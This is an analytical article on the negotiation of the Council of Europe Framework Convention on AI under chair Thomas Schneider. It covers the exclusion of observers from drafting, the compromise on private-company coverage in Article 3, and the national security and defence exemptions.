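# Criticism of the Council of Europe AI Convention negotiations chaired by Thomas Schneider

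## How the treaty was negotiated and why observers were shut out of the drafting

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first binding international treaty on AI. States negotiated it between 2022 and 2024 in a Council of Europe committee chaired by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider. Civil society groups and academics who followed the talks criticized governments mainly for drafting the text without observers in the room, letting each state choose how the rules apply to private companies, and exempting national security.

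The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside Europe can join many of its treaties. A framework convention sets out principles and general duties, and each state chooses the laws and measures it will use to meet them. A state or the European Union can sign to show its intention, but it becomes a Party, bound by the treaty, only when it ratifies. The AI Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

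Preparatory work began in September 2019, according to Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied whether a treaty was feasible, consulted widely, and delivered a list of possible elements in December 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty. The CAI first met on 4 April 2022, and Schneider chaired it from that month. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists ten plenary meetings up to March 2024, when the negotiators settled the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

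The CAI's terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote and let everyone else attend without one. The non-voting "participants" included the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See, as well as the Conference of INGOs, which is the Council of Europe's own assembly of non-governmental organisations. The "observers" included Israel, a number of internet companies and some twenty outside bodies, among them Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce.

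### The decision of September 2022 and the challenge in January

The committee's papers date the exclusion of observers from the drafting to September 2022, although accounts of the dispute usually place it in January 2023. At the second plenary, on 21–23 September 2022, delegates had a first text, the chair's "zero draft". According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), some delegates wanted a smaller group to work on it, and wanted to publish a description only once they had agreed the main elements. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), dated 23 September, records that a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty would prepare the text and report to the plenary.

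The words "potential Parties" limited admission to those with the capacity to sign a treaty, which no non-governmental organisation has. The resulting division was odd because it matched neither voting rights nor the lists in the terms of reference. The United States and Canada could attend although they had no vote. The Conference of INGOs was on the same list as the United States but had to stay out, while Israel was on the same list as AlgorithmWatch and qualified.

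On the evening of 4 January 2023, a group of observers wrote to the committee to object. The signatories included AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to sit in and watch. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2023) shows that the CAI's Bureau, the small steering body around the chair, discussed the letter the next day. The Bureau advised keeping the September decision while explaining fully how observers would stay involved. At the third plenary on 11–13 January, the observers pressed for permission to watch the drafting, and four member states spoke in favour of closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023).

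Schneider replied that the committee had already decided the matter, so the question was whether its voting members wished to revise that decision. He said that the Council of Europe's practice was to involve outsiders in treaty-making, but that this did not mean everyone could take part in every step. The committee would meet in plenary before and after each meeting of the drafting group. Observers could comment and propose wording at the first plenary. Within a few days of the drafting session, they would receive the new draft with reasons for the changes, and they could respond in writing and at the next plenary. The committee endorsed this arrangement and upheld the September decision. At the same meeting, it admitted four more organisations as observers, to the plenary only.

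On paper, observers kept much of their access. The scheme that the committee endorsed allowed them to see the final text before the plenary adopted it, although Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, summarising a report by the news site Euractiv, said that they would not.

Hoxtell found that observers received drafts but had little time to comment meaningfully, and that they often had to repeat written comments aloud in plenary to be sure delegates had registered them. The drafting group's documents were also classified, so observers could not consult their own members on them, and umbrella bodies could offer little more than their delegates' opinions. The shortage of time was already apparent in January, when Schneider apologised for circulating a revised zero draft finished only the week before. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions*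 (2023), the plenary asked for papers "well in advance" in future. It scheduled its next meeting for 1 February, nineteen days later.

The public saw drafts at longer intervals, in February, July and December 2023, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In April 2023, Global Partners Digital, one of the observers, published *First thoughts on the revised zero draft*, which opened with a note that its comments rested "solely on public documents".

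### Who wanted the room closed

The official minutes attribute the request to exclude observers from the drafting only to "some Delegations", but Euractiv named the United States. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes Euractiv's report, which relied on anonymous sources. According to that report, the United States made the request so that countries' positions would not become public. The plenary reportedly took no formal decision on the request, but the Council of Europe's secretariat, under American pressure, wrote the minutes as though it had.

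The business organisation ICC, which had no part in the human rights campaign, partly corroborates this account. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, a report to its members misdated 2022, says that the United States made the proposal in September, that Canada and the United Kingdom supported it, and that it had not been formally approved by consensus. ICC was not disinterested, since it was among those excluded. But its earlier note, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), does not mention a drafting group and says ICC looks forward to contributing to the drafting, which is hard to explain if everyone in the room had noticed a decision.

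The September list of decisions is evidence against this account, since it includes the drafting group and ends with the committee adopting the list. But the secretariat prepared that document too, so it cannot settle a complaint about the secretariat. Both versions may be true. The discussion may have ended without a clear call for consensus, and delegates may then have approved the list at the close of a three-day meeting without contesting the item. Whatever happened, the entry meant that in January the observers had to persuade states to overturn a decision. Without it, the states that wanted a closed group would have had to argue for one.

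The countries came fairly close to reopening the decision to exclude observers from the drafting. The ICC reported that Slovenia and Austria were receptive until the United Kingdom and the EU suggested upholding the decision, and the other countries then agreed unanimously. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes, 2023), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog eleven days after the plenary, blamed "the urging of non-Member States". That account is incomplete. A non-member did propose the exclusion, but non-members had no vote to impose it, and the United Kingdom is a member state.

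A later account by Hoxtell, of the Global Public Policy Institute, assigns responsibility more widely. In it, the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, at first favoured open drafting but gave way after some EU governments joined the United Kingdom and the United States in pressing for confidentiality. Hoxtell held seven interviews in July and August 2025: two with members of the CAI's Bureau and one each with a government negotiator, a Commission representative, a civil society representative, a private sector representative and an AI expert. The passage on the Commission is based on the interviews with the Commission and civil society representatives. The Commission's representative had some reason to remember it as reluctant, but the civil society representative had less. The ICC's report that the EU asked to keep the closed group is consistent with the Commission having already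 given way. None of these accounts attributes the proposal for the closed group to Schneider, though he defended the group once it existed.

### The mandate and the precedents

In the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, seven organisations described themselves as observers "not part of the drafting group". They also drew the committee's attention to a judgment that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee meetings, but acknowledged that it did not bind the Council of Europe. Eleven groups objected more sharply on 4 July in a further *Civil Society Statement* (2023). They deeply regretted their exclusion from "formal and informal meetings" of the drafting group, and said this was contrary to both the committee's terms of reference and established practice.

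The charge about the terms of reference is weaker than that statement makes it look. The groups quoted an instruction to help strengthen "the role and meaningful participation of civil society" in the committee's work, but left out its opening words, "where relevant". Another clause requires "an inclusive consultation process". Neither clause mentions drafting sessions, and a committee that takes comments before and after each session can plausibly claim to consult. Hoxtell, who also holds that the exclusion went against the terms, reads them as mandating meaningful participation, which is a fair reading of their purpose. If observers lacked the time to study drafts and the freedom to share them, one can doubt that their participation was meaningful, but the fault would then lie in how the committee ran the consultation, not in excluding observers from the drafting sessions.

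The comparison with CAHAI is stronger. There, non-state members could speak, submit papers and join the working groups, and Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes recall civil society taking part in all the meetings for two years. AlgorithmWatch, in its *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*, expected to continue as an official observer in the CAI's negotiations. Schneider cited the same history to defend closed drafting. He argued that CAHAI was the first stage of a single process and that its insights had gone into the zero draft, so civil society had already shaped the starting text. But CAHAI wrote a feasibility study and a list of elements, neither of which bound any government. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of what states will tolerate when they bargain over obligations, and an equally weak substitute for access to that bargaining.

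Critics also cited two older treaties and got a date wrong on each. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes trace the closed format to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which they place shortly after the attacks of 11 September, when police cooperation was the priority. Ministers adopted that treaty in November 2001, but an expert committee had drafted it between 1997 and 2000, and negotiations ended before the attacks. If its drafting was as closed as the article implies, the attacks cannot have been the reason, and the precedent is harder to dismiss as an exception.

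Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, written before the last round of talks, contrasts the AI negotiations with those for the data protection treaty "Convention 108+", which it says states signed in January 1981 after civil society had taken part in the talks. That is the date of the original data protection convention, as the Council of Europe's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1981) confirms. Convention 108+ is the modernised version, which states agreed in 2018, and the Verfassungsblog article calls this later process open and inclusive. The comparison still holds with the date corrected, and is if anything stronger, because the later process is recent and concerned digital rights. However, it rests largely on the critics' own testimony.

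The groups appealed to established practice and Schneider to the "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation", and each could therefore point to a different treaty in support. The word "inclusive" was also used in two ways. At the September plenary, Jan Kleijssen, the Council of Europe director responsible for the work, praised the organisation's long record of inclusiveness, which he explained as the equal footing of all member states and the involvement of non-member states.

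### Candour, speed and leaks

Schneider told Swissinfo that "the delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in"; only then could they find a compromise and convince their governments that they had given everything. Euractiv attributed a similar motive to the Americans, saying they wanted to hide their positions from the public. Both reasons assume that delegates bargain more freely when nobody outside can attribute a concession to them. This argument is respectable, and it is the only one the officials gave that counts against admitting silent observers as well as speaking ones. But the secrecy also prevents voters from finding out what their government traded away.

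Officials also told Hoxtell that a states-only group would be faster. More speakers would have slowed the drafting, but the observers' fallback request was only to watch, which would have taken up no speaking time. Commission officials delayed the talks more than the observers did. They deliberately held them back until the EU had its negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining started only in the spring of 2023. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* reports that eight civil society groups had urged the EU not to stall. The committee finished four months after its original deadline of 15 November 2023.

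Drafts of the treaty did leak. Statewatch published the zero draft with delegations' comments on it, and an academic chair on AI regulation obtained the version of 6 January 2023 and discussed it in *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. States and observers had both received the zero draft, so either could have leaked it. Information still got out after observers were excluded from the drafting, though more might have leaked if they had stayed. Before the final round, Swissinfo reported where the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain and Switzerland stood on the rules for companies.

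### What observers obtained from outside

A government negotiator told Hoxtell that civil society arguments had influenced positions and changed the wording of the treaty and, above all, of its Explanatory Report, a non-binding official commentary that helps to interpret it. Hoxtell lists as gains the Article 16 duty to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, language on environmental impact assessments in the Explanatory Report, and a phrase about human rights obligations in the security exemption.

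Observers deserve at most part of the credit for Article 16. The zero draft of September 2022, written before the drafting group had met, already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, and in January 2023 Schneider himself proposed putting a general duty of assessment into the treaty. Observers may well have helped to keep and develop that duty, but they did not introduce it. In July 2023 they asked for assessments open to the public and a compulsory register of the AI systems that public authorities use. Article 16 requires Parties to ensure that risks and impacts are documented, but not to publish the results or keep a register.

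Observers ended up with less on the environment than the zero draft had offered. That draft included sustainability and environmental protection in its chapter on principles, according to the Council of Europe report on the September plenary. By early 2024, Swissinfo reported, the draft left out the effects of AI systems on the environment and energy. The EU openly supported the observers' call to bring the subject back, and it returned in the Explanatory Report, which is not legally binding.

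## How the rules for private companies became a choice for each state

Whether to cover private companies was one of the hardest arguments in the closed drafting group. The United States accepted binding rules on AI in the public sector, including systems that companies run for public bodies, but refused binding rules on what companies do on their own behalf. The European Commission resisted this exclusion.

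Delegates considered two models. Under the opt-in model, the Convention would bind only public bodies unless a state chose to extend it to companies. Under the opt-out model, it would cover companies by default, but a state could exempt them. According to Hoxtell, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American preference for opt-in, while the Commission strongly supported opt-out, as did civil society groups. A government could keep its companies outside the Convention under either model, but under opt-out it would have to exempt them more openly.

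### The drafts from June 2023 to March 2024

American delegates presented the opt-in model as a treaty clause at a plenary in Strasbourg, days before Euractiv reported it on 6 June 2023. The clause would have let any Party "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" to AI systems other than those used by the Party or on its behalf. This wording comes from *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, a forum post of Euractiv's report labelled as a summary by the chatbot Claude, so it may not be exact. As quoted, the clause gave a state no duties concerning companies acting on their own account unless the state made a declaration.

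Euractiv called this unusual, since states normally declare which parts of a treaty they will not accept. It also reported that the Council of Europe's secretariat had gone along with the idea because it wanted to attract as many states as possible. Schneider openly said that wide participation was an aim of the talks. Only one source, who was anonymous, suggested that the secretariat also hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it does for the cybercrime convention.

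The same report contrasted the American proposal with the committee's mandate, which mentions a "binding legal instrument of a transversal character". That phrase is weak evidence against the proposal, because "transversal" could equally mean that the rules should cut across the public and private sectors or across fields such as health and policing. The mandate also says only that the convention "can be composed of" such an instrument, according to the fuller quotation in the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024).

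The committee published a consolidated working draft in July 2023. Hoxtell found from the lists of participants that considerably fewer company representatives attended the plenaries after that. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had all taken part. Industry representatives had realised early on that the treaty would set high-level principles for governments to interpret and create no direct duties for companies, so they had little reason to keep arguing.

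By December the governments had still not agreed whom the treaty should cover. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, after the second reading, contained three versions of the scope article:

- Option A applied the Convention to every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each Party would only undertake "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
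- Option C covered everyone in principle but set different duties in a later chapter. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for public bodies, and "steps to address progressively risks and impacts" from private ones.

None of these versions contained the American declaration clause or a right to exempt companies. Both ideas were under discussion again before the last round in March 2024, when, according to Swissinfo, the drafting group had drawn up two options. The opt-out version bound the public and private sectors but allowed a state to exempt its companies temporarily, with a review after a few years. The opt-in version bound only the public sector, while governments could "seek to ensure" adequate measures for the private sector. Swissinfo interpreted this wording to mean that the measures would not be legally enforceable.

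### The arguments on each side

Canada, Japan and Britain argued that treaties of this kind traditionally protect citizens against the state, not against private individuals. That is a fair description of the classic human rights treaties, but other Council of Europe treaties require states to act against wrongs committed mostly by private people. The Explanatory Report's list of relevant instruments includes the conventions on human trafficking, the sexual abuse of children and domestic violence. The opt-out model would have worked in the same way, by obliging governments to regulate companies rather than binding companies directly.

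The United States made a more specific argument about legal authority. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Existing authority also covered companies working for those agencies, so the United States could accept rules for contractors. American negotiators told the committee that they could sign only if the rules for other private companies were opt-in.

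This explains why the United States could not promise to regulate its companies, but it explains less well why the country rejected the opt-out model, which would have let it exempt them. One possible reason is that the exemption would have been temporary, and negotiators could not know what Congress would do before it expired. The United States may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. An insider told Swissinfo that it preferred to lower the standard for everyone because under the opt-out model it "would have to come clean". Hoxtell also concludes that the eventual compromise spared Washington from openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order.

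American industry groups wanted the same result for commercial reasons. On 24 January 2024 they wrote to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, to "strongly recommend against the inclusion of binding standards for private industry". They warned that such standards would jeopardise American leadership in AI, and complained that the EU had already passed technology laws that discriminated against American companies. Swissinfo suggests that the American position was a reaction to industry pressure. Companies may have lobbied earlier, but this letter cannot have caused the American position, because the United States had proposed the opt-in clause more than seven months before it.

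In an open letter signed by more than 90 organisations and academics, campaigners asked the negotiating states to cover both the public and private sectors, and also raised national security. Karsten Donnay, a political scientist at the University of Zurich who signed the letter, told Swissinfo, "We either include everyone or no one." Another signatory, Tarek Naguib of the Swiss group Humanrights.ch, welcomed a treaty open to states beyond Europe but thought exempting companies would signal that human rights were negotiable.

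Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy went further and said that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI. The Commission argued more cautiously that AI can endanger rights whoever deploys it, so a treaty covering only the public sector would be too limited. The official commentary supports the Commission's version. Its examples of risky uses include credit decisions, recruitment, targeted advertising and the selection of online content, which are mostly the work of private companies, but also welfare benefits, policing, border control and criminal justice. Companies clearly account for much of the danger, but the list doesn't show that they are a greater threat than governments.

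The Commission also had little leverage. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members thought wide participation was more important than an ambitious text. The EU's own AI Act, then nearing completion, would regulate companies in Europe regardless of the treaty. The EU therefore had little to lose at home from a weaker treaty, and its negotiators accepted flexibility to get a more global agreement.

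### What Article 3(1) requires

The final clause has two parts. In the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to "apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report defines both terms broadly. A public authority is any public-law body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, or a private person exercising official powers. Private actors acting on its behalf include those working under a government contract or providing public services.

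Article 3(1)(b) covers everything else that companies do. It requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose, which is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies. It can apply Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the Convention's substance: the general duties and principles, remedies, procedural safeguards and risk assessment.

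The Explanatory Report says that the duty to "address" the problem requires a Party to adopt or maintain actual measures, so discussing it is not enough. But a Party need not pass new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". At least on this reading, a state could therefore comply by keeping its existing laws and supporting a voluntary industry code. The Convention contains no test of how much is enough, apart from the broad reference to its purpose.

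Some limits apply whichever course a state takes. It may not use the clause to reduce its existing international human rights obligations. Article 34 prohibits all reservations except one for federal states, so a government cannot use a reservation to exclude the duty concerning companies. Article 26, which is outside Chapters II to VI, requires every Party to have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. On its wording, that includes the duty to address risks from companies.

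Article 3's split between a full duty and a lesser one resembles Option B of December 2023, while the phrase "address risks and impacts" comes from Option C. The negotiators dropped Option C's word "progressively", so the duty applies in full from the start. Gradual application appears only in the Explanatory Report, where the drafters say they expect states that have not applied the Convention's rules to companies to develop their approach over time, though Article 3 does not oblige them to. The final text also omits the review and the time limit in the opt-out proposal, and a Party may amend its declaration at any time, in either direction.

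The Commission secured a compulsory declaration, with "shall" in the treaty replacing the "may" in the American draft of June 2023. Each state must therefore make its choice public, although it is much easier for a government to promise "other appropriate measures" than to announce an exemption.

Hoxtell concludes that "the opt-in approach prevailed". This is true of Chapters II to VI, which cover companies acting on their own account only if a state chooses to apply them. But the other states still have duties concerning companies, so the conclusion could mislead, and Hoxtell's later remark that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications is too strong. The introductory part of the Explanatory Report overstates the treaty's requirements by describing its obligations as aiming at "full compliance with this Framework Convention" in both sectors, which Article 3 does not demand. The lawyer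 Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also treats the Convention as regulating the use of AI by both public authorities and private actors, but links the way it does so to the setting in which states negotiated it.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, gave its opinion in April 2024, after the negotiators had settled the text and before ministers adopted it. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an account by Rotenberg's organisation, CAIDP, reports that the Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The account also refers to "a significant loophole". The Assembly's complaint is accurate, since the draft it reproduced already had the two-part structure, and the final text keeps it.

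### One hiring tool in three settings

The Explanatory Report names recruitment among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. For example, software that ranks job applicants by their CVs might mark down women who have taken career breaks.

If a ministry pays a recruitment firm to screen candidates with this software, the firm is acting on the ministry's behalf and the whole Convention applies. The state must have measures to protect equality, transparency and accountability, and must ensure that someone assesses the risks and documents them. If the tool significantly affects an applicant's human rights, she must be able to obtain information about it and challenge the decision before a competent authority. The government can choose how to do this, for example through legislation or contract terms. If the firm then uses the same software to hire its own staff, it is no longer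 acting for the ministry, and only the rules for private companies apply.

If a bank uses the software to fill its own vacancies in a state that has declared that it applies Chapters II to VI to companies, the state owes a rejected applicant the same kinds of protection as if she had applied to the ministry. The Convention allows the state to adjust its measures to the severity and probability of the harm, for both companies and public bodies.

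In a state that has chosen "other appropriate measures", the government must still do something about discriminatory hiring software. It might rely on its existing equality law, publish guidance for employers or encourage banks to adopt a code of conduct. But the Convention would not require the government to give the applicant information about the software or a way to challenge the result. She may well have a good claim under national discrimination law, but she would have had it without the Convention.

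The treaty does not bind the employer directly in any of these cases. Mondaq's *No Swiss AI Act*, a commentary on Switzerland's plans, describes the Convention as not self-executing, meaning it gives individuals no claims against private parties until a state writes its rules into national law. The applicant's position therefore depends on both her government's declaration and the legislation that implements it.

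### What the EU and Switzerland have chosen

The European Union has chosen to apply the full rules to companies. When the Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, it attached a draft declaration, which appears in a document of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet. Under the declaration, the EU would use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The governments approved the declaration, with its substance unchanged, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) of 21 April, and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

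The practical effect on European companies is small. Under the decision, the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, so companies have no second set of rules to follow. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew during the negotiations that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the Convention. The declaration leaves a possible gap, because the Convention covers an AI system from its design onwards, but the EU's wording appears not to cover a company that develops a system in the EU and supplies it only abroad.

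Still, the declaration makes a domestic policy a commitment to other states. If the EU weakened the AI Act so far that its law no longer met Chapters II to VI, it would breach the Convention. It could avoid the breach by amending its declaration, but only publicly. Only the EU as a whole becomes a Party, so its declaration covers the law of all 27 member states.

Switzerland is heading towards lighter rules for companies. A government overview published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, distinguished a minimal way of implementing the Convention from a wider one. *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), a guide from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), explains that the state would have more extensive duties than private actors under the minimal version, and similar duties under the wider one. Another option was to follow the AI Act closely, which would have eased access to the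 EU market but meant dense regulation in Switzerland.

BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two parts of the government's February 2025 plan: a bill covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and a separate plan, due by the end of 2026, for measures that need no legislation. According to BFH, the rules will apply primarily to the state. Legal changes will be sector-specific where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

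The softer measures might include voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. Participants from politics, business, academia and civil society discussed these at a meeting in February 2026 chaired by the minister Albert Rösti, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). The media and energy industries presented ideas for regulating themselves. Participants broadly welcomed the mix of binding and non-binding measures, partly because legislation usually takes several years. Critics of the treaty had feared that states would use its flexibility this way, but the Explanatory Report expressly allows voluntary measures, and Switzerland also plans a law.

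In October 2026 the Swiss government was still basing its AI policy on the Convention, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). It was also planning a survey of where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates. The justice ministry has until the end of 2026 to prepare the bill for public consultation. The bill should show which of the Convention's rules Swiss companies will have to follow.

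## The exemptions for national security, defence and research

The Convention's full rules apply to public authorities regardless of what their government declares about companies, but Article 3 also contains exemptions for national security, research and defence. The national security exemption drew the most criticism.

Under Article 3(2) of the treaty text published by the Council of Europe, a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A state may still choose to apply the Convention to its intelligence services. The exemption applies "with the understanding that" these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

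Article 3(4) excludes matters "relating to national defence" from the Convention, without conditions and without giving states a choice. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the national security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out. A company working for an intelligence service can therefore be exempt. A system with both security and civilian uses remains under the Convention for its civilian uses. Regular police work is also covered "if and insofar as" national security is not at stake. For defence, the drafters borrowed the wording of the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. They add that international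 law still covers military AI.

### How the security clause changed

As late as July 2023, the draft treaty had no security exemption in its scope article. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Schneider prepared with the secretariat's help, let states restrict the treaty's principles for reasons such as national security and defence, but only where their domestic law and international obligations already allowed it. Asterisks marked these passages as the chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed, so they are not evidence that governments had accepted them.

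The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 offered four security clauses. One kept the earlier approach, allowing a state to restrict particular provisions where this was "necessary to protect essential national security interests". Under two others, states would not have to apply the Convention at all to AI that protected such interests. These first three clauses applied only if the activities complied with international law. The fourth preserved a state's ability to take measures "that it determines are necessary" for its security, consistent with its international obligations.

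The final clause resembles the versions that released states altogether, but is looser. The negotiators dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". However, they did not adopt the fourth version's wording, which would have expressly let each state judge its own needs.

### The American and European positions

According to Hoxtell, American officials argued for covering security uses of AI, while the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include them. The usual account of the talks, in which the United States weakened the treaty and the EU defended it, is roughly right about private companies, but the roles seem to have been reversed on national security.

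The Commission's position followed the AI Act. Its 2021 proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states insisted on also excluding security and intelligence, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes, and the Commission then held that the Convention must do the same. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

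The Americans reportedly wanted the treaty to cover security for two reasons. Governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, could then join only if they accepted rules on their security activities. They also thought that if the treaty was to become a global standard, states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves. The second reason holds whichever states join, but the first is weaker than it sounds, because the Parties can turn away unwelcome applicants anyway. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) explains that a non-member state that took no part in the talks can join only by invitation, with the Parties' unanimous consent.

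The evidence for the American position is thin. It comes from only two of Hoxtell's interviews, one with a government negotiator from an unnamed country and one with a civil society representative. The representative had little reason to flatter the United States, since civil society had opposed it over the treatment of companies and closed drafting.

The evidence about the EU is stronger. The Commission's representative told Hoxtell about the missing mandate, and Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, write that the Commission lobbied to exclude systems developed exclusively for security and defence. The EU's 2025 proposal to conclude the treaty, published by EU Monitor, notes that the AI Act has a similar exclusion and cites Article 4(2).

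Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, described a trade-off between a treaty's depth and the number of states willing to join, and emphasised the need to keep the United States, Canada and Japan on board. That explains the clause on companies, but if Hoxtell's interviewees are right, the security exemption was mainly a concession to EU governments.

The Convention's exemption also looks wider than the one in the AI Act, which covers systems used "exclusively" for national security, while the Convention exempts activities "related to" protecting national security. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, a summary of Euractiv's reporting, described the draft's exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement as much broader than the Act's. The treaty's wording supports this for security, although the Explanatory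 Report narrows the gap by limiting the exemption to the parts of an activity that relate to security. The final treaty has no separate exemption for law enforcement.

### The case against a blanket exemption

Civil society groups accepted that security could justify limits on particular rules, but objected to a general exemption from the treaty. Their joint letter of July 2023, published in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), asked for a treaty "without blanket exemptions" for defence or national security. ECNL represented the Conference of INGOs (CINGO) on the committee.

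CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) makes the fullest legal argument. Seven other observers endorsed the paper, according to ECNL. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict rights such as privacy and free expression for national security, but only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Courts allow governments some latitude in applying this test, but not a blanket exception. CINGO therefore wanted the AI treaty either to omit any mention of national security or to mention it only as a ground for restrictions that meet these conditions.

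A government that relies on a restriction must show why it needed to depart from a particular rule, while one that relies on an exemption only has to show that the activity relates to national security, and then none of the rules apply.

Critics also objected that the term "national security" is vague. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* warned that it could cover face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles. The Convention does not define the term. The Explanatory Report treats policing and border control as ordinary public-sector activities, which makes it harder for a government to exempt them entirely, but the report is not binding.

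In practice, each state is the first to judge what concerns its security, and other Parties have few ways to check that judgment. A state must declare how it will deal with companies, but it need not declare when it uses the security exemption. The periodic reports that Parties must submit under Article 24 do not have to cover it either, as the Icelandic parliamentarian Ævarsdóttir pointed out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), her report on the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. The Conference of the Parties can recommend an interpretation of the exemption, but its recommendations are not binding.

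EU governments replied that security is a matter for each state. This explains why the Commission could not negotiate on it, but the argument is weaker in the Council of Europe, whose members already accept limits on their security services under the European Convention on Human Rights. Ævarsdóttir also cited the data protection treaty Convention 108+, which covers data processing for national security but allows exceptions. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves security to the member states, so it did not stop them from accepting similar duties themselves.

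The Statute gives the defence exemption a firmer legal basis, but the European Convention on Human Rights applies to military activities. Babická and Giacomin point out that it allows states to suspend some obligations in wartime, which would be unnecessary if it did not apply to war. The drafters could therefore have included defence in the AI Convention. Ævarsdóttir proposed a single clause allowing states to restrict the treaty where necessary for security or defence, but ministers adopted the treaty without it.

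### Whether the human rights proviso adds a duty

The main reply to the charge that the exemption is a free pass is the proviso in Article 3(2), which Hoxtell counts as a victory for civil society. The Explanatory Report states that exempted activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law. Activities that interfere with human rights need a legal basis, must respect the essence of those rights and, where the state's existing obligations require it, must be necessary and proportionate.

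On human rights, however, the proviso restates duties that an intelligence service would have without it. It refers to "applicable" international law, meaning law that already binds the state. Article 21 separately preserves existing rights, and the drafters say they did not intend any provision to create new human rights obligations. The text supports Ævarsdóttir's conclusion that the reference to human rights "does not change the nature of the exemption".

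The proviso could be read as a condition, so that a state loses the exemption if it violates human rights. The "if" in the December drafts would have supported this reading more clearly. "With the understanding that" sounds more like a shared assumption, although "must" in the Explanatory Report supports reading the proviso as a condition.

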